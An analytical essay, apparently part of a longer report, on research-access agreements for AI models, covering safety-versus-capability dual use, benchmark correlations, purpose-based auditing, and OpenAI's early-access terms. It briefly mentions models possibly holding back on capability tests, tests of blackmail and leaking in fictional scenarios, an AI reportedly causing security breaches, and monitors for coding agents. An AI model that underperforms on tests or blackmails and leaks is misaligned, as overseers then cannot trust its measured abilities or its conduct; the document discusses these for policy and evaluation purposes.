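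**A researcher who joins a rival.** After a year of privileged access to one company's model, a researcher takes a job at a competitor. Changing jobs is not drift, and neither is having a better sense of which experiments are worth running, since a grant cannot sensibly cover everything a person has learned about the field. But if the grant's limit extends to methods, it is drift to use a training method developed under the grant to make the competitor's models more capable, even if the researcher carried the method only in memory. It would not be drift if the researcher had already published the method with the grantor's consent and without conditions, because then anyone could use it. Passing on a confidential detail of the first company's model would instead be a leak, whatever the competitor did with it.

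**A company that trains on its testers' findings.** An AI company invites outsiders to attack an unreleased model and promises to use their findings only to make its models safer. It trains the next version to refuse the attacks that succeeded, which is what the testers agreed to. It then trains a commercial security product on their records of the model's most skilful hacking, which is drift by the grantor. Even the safety training can break stricter terms. A model trained on the test questions may pass the test without becoming any safer, and a rule like the EU Code's for post-market tests would have required the testers' permission first.

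## Whether safety research can be separated from capability work

A grant "for safety research only" keeps capability work out only if someone can tell the two apart. Capability work is work whose result makes models able to do more, whatever its motive. According to the dual-use argument, no stable line separates it from safety research:

1. Many safety methods make models more useful.
2. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means drawing those abilities out.
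3. Other people can reuse the results of safety research, such as methods, tests and data.
4. So a rule that names only the field of research excludes very little.

Each of the first three premises could be true of only half the field, and then the conclusion would be too strong.

### From alignment method to chatbot

The standard example for the first premise is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people prefer. It had both a safety motive and a capability motive from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly, and that a robot may satisfy a bad formula without doing what anyone wanted. They linked this problem to worries that AI systems' objectives would not match human values. They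 also expected a solution to extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks.

In their experiments, people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices from the rule

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards the network assigns to each clip. The agent then trained to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible, while new comparisons kept correcting the predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach complicated new behaviours, such as a backflip.

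OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the RLHF stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally. The team concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

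The safety gains were partial. The retrained models invented information about half as often on tasks that required them to use only a given text (21% against 41%), and they wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages when instructed to be respectful. They did not improve significantly on two tests of bias, and they usually followed harmful instructions.

It is less clear that RLHF made the models more capable. GPT-3 could already answer questions about code if the user prompted it carefully, and RLHF on its own lowered scores on some standard reading and translation tests. RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which a commercial product needed. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the method became central to commercial chatbots. Researchers disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains, since the chat interface was also new to most people and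 training on good example conversations might have worked nearly as well. Either way, a "safety research only" rule would probably have allowed the 2017 project.

Interpretability took longer to become a business. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer language models to explain their safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models, as the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Companies now sell the same techniques as a way to build better models. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company offers customers a "model design environment", and it used interpretability during reinforcement learning to halve one model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

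A model that makes fewer things up is safer to rely on and easier to sell, so the same result can be called either "safety" or "capability". OpenAI looked into buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to find out how the company's own AI had caused security breaches.

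Safety work can also bring a system to market without improving its abilities. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody could sell it, so research that stops the killing would make the robot profitable.

The first premise is therefore true of some important methods, but it is about usefulness, and a grantor has to decide whether usefulness is what it wants to restrict. A ban on commercial use would cover the sale of an RLHF-trained chatbot, while a ban on making models more capable might not.

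### Drawing out dangerous abilities

If a tester asks a model to break into a computer and gets a clumsy attempt, the model may be unable to do better or it may be holding back. Some tests don't distinguish between the two. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out that a failed attempt counts as safe on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. An incompetent model can therefore get a good safety score. To find out what a malicious user could get the model to do, testers need to draw out its abilities with better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning. This is called capability elicitation, and product builders want the same skill.

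This supports the second premise for tests of dangerous ability, but drawing out an ability is different from adding one. A better prompt can draw out an ability without changing the model. Fine-tuning on solved exercises may teach the model something new or only bring out what it had already learned, and researchers often can't tell which from the scores alone.

The premise also fails for much other evaluation work. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how likely models are to use dangerous abilities rather than how skilled they are. A tester can check whether a model flatters its users, or treats job applicants differently by race, without making it better at anything.

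### Tests and tools with buyers

The third premise is easiest to see with automated tests. A test consists of tasks and a way of grading them. If a program does the grading, reinforcement learning can use the same tasks and treat the grades as rewards, so the test can become a training environment with very little change.

Mechanize sells environments of this kind to leading AI companies. A model attempts a realistic task, such as debugging an application, and its grade becomes the reward that trains it. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said the company would produce "the data and evals necessary for comprehensively automating work". All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, the research group behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch,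 according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle.

There is no sign that the founders took privileged access or confidential data with them, so this is not a known case of purpose drift. Epoch also studied AI progress more than it developed safety methods. But people who are good at finding what models cannot yet do have skills that are valuable to a company trying to train models to do those things.

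AI companies give Apollo Research early access to their models. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said it would continue to evaluate frontier models, and that a separate product arm "productizes the research". It now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. In September 2026, it argued that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, for their testing to be meaningful.

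Apollo took some precautions. An outside firm valued the intellectual property that the new company wanted, and the company paid the non-profit that amount. Apollo also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The payment compensated the non-profit, but an AI company that had given Apollo access for research might still object to a product built on what Apollo learned, depending on the terms of that access.

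Luthien, another safety non-profit, also decided to become a public benefit corporation in 2026. It wanted to join a start-up programme that requires a for-profit structure, and said grants moved too slowly for a market in which companies were quickly adopting coding agents.

Selling a monitoring tool doesn't make it capability work. Apollo's chief executive has argued for selling such tools, and *The case for AGI safety products* requires that they "directly and differentially speed up AGI safety", which means helping safety more than they help AI progress in general. A commenter on the piece, who was also thinking of building safety monitors, worried that they might in practice just make AI reliable enough for commercial use. The commenter suggested asking whether the capability team of a company that cared only about profit would build the same thing. Such a team probably would build a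 coding monitor, since customers don't want agents that delete their databases. The question therefore helps identify dual-use work, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to forbid.

### What the word "safety" excludes

Even if much safety research is dual-use, a rule that limits access to safety research still clearly excludes some uses, such as running a customer-service bot or writing advertisements. It is harder to say how many projects that look like research the rule would exclude.

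In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks labelled "safety" measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a company can raise its safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

They began with a table of scores for m models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differed most:

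capability score of model i = Σ_j w_j z_ij

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this single number captured about 71% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, turned round where necessary so that higher meant safer. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

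ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (m(m² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
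| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
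| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −86.0% |

About half of the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability and to the amount of computing used in training. The split sometimes ran through the middle of a subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, and researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. Write p(c) for the share of answers that are right when the model's confidence is c. The score then has two parts:

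Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The Brier score has two parts. The first is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model gets more answers right with high confidence, so a more knowledgeable model gets a better score even if its calibration has not changed. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the square root of the calibration error alone. General progress could therefore count as success for one project on "calibration" but not for another.

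Ren and colleagues also explain why people use the safety label so freely. Work by a well-known safety team tends to count as safety work automatically, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to funders. Whether an area counts as safety is, in their words, "often sociological rather than scientific". Applicants for privileged access have the same incentive to describe their work as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in public debate, which gives researchers further reasons to want their work included.

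These results support the fourth step of the dual-use argument less directly than they may seem to. Ren and colleagues asked whether general progress can pass for safety progress, whereas a grantor mainly fears that safety research will yield something useful for capability work. The answers can differ, as they do for WMDP. Ren and colleagues consider it unlikely to make general progress look like safety progress, because scores fall as models improve, but it tests for knowledge that a hacking business would want.

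The correlations also describe differences between whole models, and are weak evidence of what a particular method does. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but Ouyang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning. Both were versions of the same model, so a larger base model could not explain the gain in scores.

Rank correlation also ignores how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability. If every stronger model gained only a hundredth of a point on a benchmark, its rank correlation with capability would be perfect, but gains that small would give nobody much to advertise. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), nostalgebraist objected that the paper mentions "slope" in a diagram without defining it in the methods.

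### Later evidence

Studies since then have mostly found that safety does not closely track capability, though the results vary. *PropensityBench* compared models' safety with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. That fits the low or negative correlations Ren and colleagues had found for other tests of behaviour.

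Wang and colleagues used a simpler capability measure, the average of two knowledge tests, on models from 2024 and 2025. Its correlation with success at ordinary customer-service tasks was +0.60. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34 as the group grew. Both changes could be due to chance. In another comparison, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64 across seven models) disappeared at 18 models (+0.02). This is a reason to be cautious about Ren and colleagues' exact figures too, since they came from 26 chat models, all now old.

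Other researchers have asked whether safety tests agree with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare the benchmarks that had not simply tracked capability. The three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the others showed little agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared safety and capability tests across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while tests with the same safety label, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often did not. Safety may have many parts, so this disagreement doesn't make the tests bad.

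General capability is much easier to measure than safety, which matters to anyone writing access terms. A grantor could check with some confidence whether a project had made a model more capable overall, but has no comparable way to check whether the project was "about safety".

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that plenty of safety work has little capability value. Work on jailbreak resistance is a good candidate, since the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Safety training can even lower performance, as when RLHF reduced GPT-3's scores on some tests, an effect known as an "alignment tax". A grantor could list such topics and admit projects on them with few questions, but would need to revise the list regularly. Interpretability might well have been on it a few years ago, before companies began using it in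 training.

*Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, instead accepts that safety research may accidentally speed up capabilities, and asks researchers to advance safety more than they advance capabilities. This standard, known as differential progress, is probably the right one for a funder choosing between projects. RLHF might pass if one thinks that models which follow instructions were a necessary step towards safer ones, or fail if one thinks that the harm from the commercial race it encouraged outweighed its benefits. People still disagree about this years later, even with the results available, which suggests that the standard would be hard to apply to a research proposal.

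The most useful reply for access programmes is that a rule can specify what researchers may do with the model and what they may take away, without referring to their field of research.

### Three tests on one project

Suppose an outside team wants fine-tuning access to a frontier model to find out how good at hacking it could become. The team plans to train the model on 2,000 solved security exercises and test it on 100 new ones in an isolated network, before and after training. Whoever grants access could judge the project by the team's stated intent, by its expected effect, or by what the team may take away at the end.

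A test based on stated intent counts a project as safety research if the team says it wants to measure a danger. This test is easy to apply, and the grantor can cite the written statement if the team later does something else. But a security start-up could submit the same proposal, and an honest team could change its mind later. The grantor would then have to infer the purpose from what the team did.

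Judging the project by its expected effect gives different verdicts depending on which effect the grantor counts. If it is the effect on the model, the project fails, because the fine-tuning is meant to make the model better at hacking and so meets the definition of capability work. That would rule out a measurement that the developer and the public have good reason to want. If it is the effect on the world, the project may be very beneficial, provided that the altered model never gets out. Comparing the model's scores on general benchmarks before and after training would help a little, because it could show whether the training had improved only hacking or the model as a whole. But the comparison would come after the work was done, and an improvement only in hacking is hardly reassuring.

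**Permitted output.** The grantor approves the project on condition that the team works only against the isolated network and takes away only what the agreement lists. It can then decide item by item:

| Result of the project | Possible use elsewhere | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with margins of error | Little, beyond showing that the training works | May leave, and the team may publish |
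| Test exercises and grading program | Training environment for other models | May go to named evaluators only |
| Records of successful attacks | Examples for distillation into another model | Stay in the controlled system |
| Training recipe | Improving another model's hacking | Leaves only after review |
| Fine-tuned weights | A working hacking tool | Stay with the developer, who deletes them on an agreed date |

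This test suits the project best because a reviewer can examine a file without knowing anyone's motives. The grantor still needs the other two tests, because writing the list requires some idea of likely effects, and deciding whether the team should have access at all requires a stated purpose.

Withholding the exercises or the recipe also slows safety research, along with other work, because other researchers cannot reproduce a result without them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes this as a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of risky capabilities. A company that reviews every output could also hold back an embarrassing score, so the agreement should include the right to publish the scores from the start.

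An output rule is least effective at containing what the team remembers. If the researchers find that a few hundred well-chosen exercises produce most of the effect, they can tell an outsider in one sentence, and that finding may be more useful to a competitor than any of the files.

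## Whether an auditor can tell what an access was for

A grantor that gives a team access for a stated purpose may later want to know whether the team kept to it. A complete log of the team's work would show an auditor what the team did, but the auditor would still have to infer what the team was trying to achieve.

Hospitals, banks and websites face the same problem when they promise to use personal data only for certain purposes. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gave the first formal definition of what it means for a series of actions to be for a purpose. Their 2012 paper, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, added a survey and a working program.

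### The physician's X-ray

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice, which has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends it to the practice with their medical record. American health privacy law allows this if the purpose is treatment, and the physician says it was. But the physician also profits from the referral, so the hospital's auditor is suspicious.

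Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The plan need not succeed, so a referral made to get a diagnosis was for treatment even if the test failed. The action need not be necessary either, so the referral can be for treatment even if the physician could have ordered an MRI scan instead. But the action must contribute something. If the X-ray already showed what was wrong and a second opinion would add nothing, the referral was redundant and so was not for treatment.

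To compare this with ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues asked people online to judge four short stories, and analysed 187 sets of answers. In each story a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a rule that allows sharing only to treat the patient. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker planned to cut costs and the treatment happened to work, 71% said the worker had broken the rule and 24% said the worker had obeyed it. Most people therefore judged by the plan, not the result. The stories stated the case worker's goal, which may have prompted people to think about plans. An auditor would not find that goal in a log.

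### A model of planning

A purpose limit can be an only-for rule, which allows only certain purposes ("only for safety research"), or a not-for rule, which forbids certain purposes ("not for developing a competing model").

To test a log against either kind of rule, the auditor models the actor's choices as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions with uncertain results. It has five parts:

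- S, the states, or situations the actor can be in, such as having an unclear X-ray
- A, the actions the actor can take
- t(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a), a reward that measures how well action a in state s serves the purpose
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A plan σ assigns an action to every state. Its value from state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows:

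V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ_s′ t(s′ | s, σ(s)) V(σ, s′)

Write V\*(s) for the highest value that any plan can reach from state s. The value of taking action a now and following the best plan afterwards is then

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ t(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

These equations alone would allow some pointless actions. Once the patient has a diagnosis, sending the record to the practice again neither earns nor loses any reward, so a plan that includes it ties for best. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which earns nothing and ends the plan. They reject a plan if an equally good one does the same things but stops sooner.

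### The audit step by step

Under a rule that allows referrals only for treatment, the audit goes as follows.

1. The auditor builds the model, with rewards that measure treatment and nothing else.
2. The auditor checks that the log is possible in the model, for example that each state can follow from the one before.
3. A program computes V\*(s) for every state, which is the most that someone who cared only about treatment could expect to achieve.
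4. The program goes through the logged actions. It flags an action if Q\*(s, a) < V\*(s), because another action would have served treatment better. It also flags any action other than Stop if Q\*(s, a) ≤ 0, because the actor might as well have stopped.

In the hospital model, a diagnosis is worth 12, and the discount factor for delay is 0.9. The X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the physician needs the practice's test, which works 80% of the time. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, while sending the record first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the program flags the referral. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and no other action is worth more, so the program does not flag the referral.

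If the model is right, a flagged referral proves a breach, because a physician planning well and only for treatment would not have made it. But passing the audit doesn't establish the motive, because a physician who wanted only the profit would have made the same referral. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove compliance. A physician who always acted for profit would eventually get caught if they also referred patients with clear X-rays, but could pass every audit by referring only the unclear cases.

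They think this matters little, since someone who passes is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for a hospital, where the patient gets the right treatment either way. It is less reassuring for access to AI models, because a team that did the right experiments for the wrong reasons may leave with a method or a dataset, and its reasons will affect what it does with them next.

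For a not-for rule, the auditor puts the forbidden purpose into the model as the reward, and the result of a mismatch is reversed:

| Rule | Purpose in the model | Log does not fit the best plan | Log fits the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for safety research | Safety research | Breach | Inconclusive |
| Not for commercial gain | Commercial gain | Compliance | Inconclusive |

An audit can therefore prove that someone broke an only-for rule but not that they kept it, and the opposite holds for a not-for rule. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor enforcing a not-for rule should look first at logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one. The proof of compliance in the table also assumes that anyone who pursued commercial gain would do so in the best possible way, so someone who pursued it badly would look innocent.

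### An invented example: three fine-tuning runs

Tschantz and colleagues did not write about AI models, so this example and its numbers are invented. A team has access to a frontier model "only for safety research" and wants to know how good the model could become at finding security flaws. The team can afford one main fine-tuning run, either A or B, and may add a small run C afterwards.

| Run | What it does | Safety value | Commercial value |
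|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the model lightly and measures the change | 6 | 1 |
| B | Draws out the model's full ability | 9 | 50 |
| C | Teaches the model to write reports in a customer's format | 0 | 5 |

The auditor's model contains only the safety values. In that model, A is worth 6 and B is worth 9 before the main run, and C and stopping are both worth 0 after it.

Run B passes because it has the highest safety value available, and it would still pass if the team cared only about sales. Run C has a value of 0 and isn't Stop, so the program flags it as redundant. A team that chose run A would also fail, because A's safety value is 6 and B's is 9. This is perverse, since A is the more cautious experiment and a purely commercial team would have avoided it.

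Now suppose the auditor gives C a safety value of 0.2, because tidy reports might help other evaluators a little. Stopping is worth 0, so a team that runs C now passes and a team that stops after run B now fails. A change equal to about 2% of the value of B has reversed both verdicts. The auditor could subtract 0.5 from the value of every run to account for computing time and risk, which would bring C down to −0.3 and reverse the verdicts again, but would then have to justify the 0.5.

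The result therefore depends on numbers that nobody can measure precisely, and the team usually knows more than the auditor about what each run could teach. In a follow-up paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor with enough authority could make the actor state its purpose, or hand over the model it used in planning, and then check the answer against the log. This would work better if the team had to supply its estimates before the first run, because afterwards it could choose the numbers that made its log look best.

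### Mixed purposes

Most research teams have more than one aim. The usual model adds the rewards for each aim, weighted by how much the team cares about it. If safety has a weight of w and sales a weight of 1 − w, run B scores 9w + 50(1 − w) and run A scores 6w + (1 − w), so the team prefers B whatever the weights are. Run C scores 5(1 − w), so it is worth doing if the team cares about sales at all. Under the original values, an auditor could therefore detect even a slight commercial interest from run C, but could not tell from run B whether the team's commercial interest was overwhelming or absent.

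Tschantz and colleagues consider testing for a purpose by asking what the actor would have done without it. If a team would not have chosen B without the prospect of sales, B was at least partly for sales. In the invented example, this test is inconclusive because the team would have chosen B for either purpose alone.

An example from Tschantz and colleagues shows that their test can also find too many purposes. A traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a conference lecture in Washington. The traveller would drive if there were only one event, but there isn't time to drive to both, so the traveller flies to both. Each flight depends on both events, so the test counts each flight as being for both. This means the conference helped cause the flight to New York and might have to pay for it, which Tschantz and colleagues accept is counterintuitive.

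They have a clearer answer for actors who consider one purpose after another. Suppose Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games site for marketing reasons, then tells its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. In their view the message is for customer service, because marketing no longer plays a part in the decision by then. Similarly, a start-up could choose a safety topic because it expects to sell the results, design every experiment purely to measure danger, and still comply with a safety-only grant. A grantor that objects should restrict the sale of the results, because the rule on purpose might not cover it.

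### Using what one has learned

A researcher may also use confidential information without leaving any visible sign. The 2013 paper addresses this case with the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender to choose advertisements. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores 3 with women and 9 with men, and a third scores 7 with everyone. If the network doesn't know a visitor's gender and thinks both equally likely, each of the first two has an expected score of 6, so it should show the third. The auditor computes the best plan for a network that ignores gender and compares it with the log. A log in which women keep getting the first advertisement doesn't match that plan.

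Tschantz and colleagues distinguish two meanings of compliance. In the "cognitive" sense, the network complies only if it ignored gender when it chose. In the "behaviorist" sense, it complies if its actions match those of a network that had ignored gender. An auditor can check only the second. This leaves a loophole when two actions are equally good. If the third advertisement comes in two equally good versions, the network can show one to women and the other to men, and each choice still looks compliant when viewed alone.

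They offer three ways to close the loophole: ensure that only one plan is best, make the protected information optional and hard to obtain, or make the actor commit to a plan before seeing the information. The last would suit research access. A team that registers its list of experiments before it sees a model's internals cannot use those internals to choose its experiments. The commitment would not cover what a researcher does later at another company, where the grantor has no log.

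### What the method demands

The 2013 paper lists four explanations for a flag: the actor had another purpose, used forbidden information, had a different model of the situation, or planned badly. Only the first two are clearly breaches. Tschantz and colleagues admit that people are unlikely to always find the best plan and that their method holds them to too high a standard. They add that a false alarm at least shows where someone could plan better. That may be true in a hospital with settled procedures, but researchers often learn which experiment was best only after trying several.

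The auditor also needs a full model of what the actor could have done, including the options it rejected. Tschantz and colleagues tested their program on a simulated regional store of medical records. A physician could read a patient's record in case that patient came in later, or study general medical literature instead. When the physician remembered the last two actions, the model had 1,088 states and one audit took up to 27 seconds. With three actions, it had 16,250 states and an audit took about four to 70 minutes. Computers are much faster now, but someone still has to supply the states, probabilities and rewards.

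In the simulation, a physician with a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a given patient was justified in reading that patient's record only if doing so helped about 9,700 times as much as studying would. An administrator could turn this into a rule that physicians may not read a record unless they have reason to think the patient is much more likely than average to seek care. An auditor can enforce that rule without solving any equations.

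The 2011 report concludes that purpose may serve better as guidance for writing operational rules than as a direct input to an audit. It also argues that bans on conflicts of interest are justified, even when they cause some inefficiency, because motives can be hidden. For example, a hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion before they do.

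### Purpose labels in software

Many computer systems grant access based partly on its purpose, an approach known as purpose-based access control. In one early version, an administrator attaches purposes to each record and each job, and the system opens a record when the two match. For example, a nurse whose job is labelled "treatment" can open a record with the same label. Tschantz and colleagues point out that such systems assume someone has already worked out which actions are for which purpose. The labels would still match if the nurse opened the record out of curiosity.

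Later designs improve the labels without removing this problem. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) adds purpose to usage control, which has traditionally left it out. Ordinary access control checks a request only once, just before use, while usage control keeps checking afterwards. In *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026), programmers write the permitted purposes into the code that handles the data. This catches honest mistakes, such as sending billing data to a marketing function, but it relies on accurate labels. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns a user's current request to an AI agent into a short-lived certificate that limits which software tools the agent may use. The certificate is evidence about one action and does not prove that later uses of the data will fit the purpose.

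*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) explains why these systems all have the same limit. A mechanism "sees operations, not reasons". It can enforce a set of permitted operations, A(P), which stands in for the intended use, I(P). The set is sound if it permits nothing outside the intended use (A(P) ⊆ I(P)) and complete if it permits everything the issuer meant to allow (I(P) ⊆ A(P)). Someone still has to write the set and check it against the human purpose.

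There are three ways to enforce such a set. Cryptography can make a forbidden operation infeasible, a trusted component can block it, or a record can trace it to the person responsible. Mittal and Thakkar build a payment token that can pay only one merchant, up to $50, within a week, whatever its holder wants. The merchant checks each payment, and a second use of the token reveals the account behind it. But the token cannot distinguish a $50 invoice payment from a $50 bribe.

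Their scheme also does nothing about information that has already left the system. In their example, a dataset is licensed to train one model, and once the trainer has a readable copy, no key can take it back. They leave open how to trace the misuse of a trained model.

### Automated review of AI logs

An AI company has one advantage over a hospital because much of its log is text in which users often explain what they want, and another model can read these explanations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study, with the Harvard economist David Deming, that analysed 1.5 million conversations in this way. A language model labelled each message as work-related or not, among other things, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Work and personal messages were evenly split in June 2024, and a year later nearly three-quarters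 were personal.

A grantor could use the same method to look for purpose drift. If messages about a customer's product rose from almost none to half of a research team's traffic, the grantor would have reason to ask why. But while a message's subject is mostly enough to tell whether it concerns work, it may not be enough to tell safety research from product development, because the two can share a subject. Comparing the results with human labels would not settle the purpose either, since human readers cannot see the team's motives and might make the same mistakes. A team that knew about the review could also word its requests to sound like safety research.

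In cybersecurity, a request may reveal little about its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI therefore combined automated monitoring with trusted access based on users' identity. It also prohibited specific conduct, including stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorization. A reviewer can look for this conduct without first deciding whether the user is a defender.

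### Rules an auditor can check

An access agreement is easier to audit if its limits apply to acts, quantities and outputs:

| Rule on | Example | What the auditor examines | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | No training on customers' data | Training files and job logs | Breach or compliance, if the records are complete |
| Quantities | One main fine-tuning run | The number of runs | Breach or compliance, if the records are complete |
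| Outputs | Only scores may leave | The files that left | Breach or compliance for those files |
| Aims | Only for safety research | Everything the team did and could have done | Some breaches, never compliance |

With logging and export checks to keep the records complete, such rules would settle most of the invented example. The ban on customers' data could exclude run C if the format came from the customer's own documents, and nobody would have to decide whether C was worth 0 or 0.2. The auditor could allow run B without knowing the team's motive, because the output rule keeps the fine-tuned weights with the developer and removes much of the commercial value. A ban on conflicts of interest would also help, since an auditor can more easily find out whether a team member owns shares in a security business than whether those shares influenced an experiment.

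Rules of this kind can be wrong in ways that a rule on aims is not. A limit of one main run would stop an honest team from repeating a doubtful result, and a determined team could build a product from experiments that the list allows. The stated purpose is still useful because the grantor can use it to decide when to grant an exception and when to close a gap in the list.

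## Research-only terms at AI companies, and cases that tested them

The contract that safety researchers accept for early access to OpenAI's models fits on a single page. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) cover API access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini, and come on top of the company's ordinary Business Terms. They combine one rule on aims with several rules on acts:

| Term | What it limits | Whom it binds |
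|---|---|---|
| Use "only for safety research purposes" | A purpose | The researcher |
| No sharing of access rights | An act | The researcher |
| No distilling OpenAI's models or extracting its technology | Acts | The researcher |
| No using outputs to train a model | An act | The researcher |
| No infringing other people's intellectual property or privacy, and no breaking the law | Acts | The researcher |
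| OpenAI may review prompts and outputs to enforce the terms | A purpose, loosely | OpenAI |
| OpenAI may change or withdraw access without notice | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI may use any feedback "without restriction" | Nothing | Nobody |

### What the early-access terms leave open

The terms don't define "safety research". OpenAI's invitation to researchers listed capability elicitation among its topics, so a researcher who spent a month getting the best possible performance out of a new model could fairly claim to have stayed within the limit. The limit also applies only to the researcher's use of the service, so it probably wouldn't stop the researcher from later selling a test suite built with early access.

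The ban on training is easier to check, and it is unusually broad. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbids customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, but lets them train classifiers, which sort data into categories, if they don't distribute or sell them. The early-access terms have no such exception. A safety researcher who trained a small detector of deceptive answers on an unreleased model's transcripts would apparently break those terms, though a paying customer could do the same with a released model. The ban stops distillation without anyone having to judge motives, but it also stops some of the work the programme is presumably meant to encourage.

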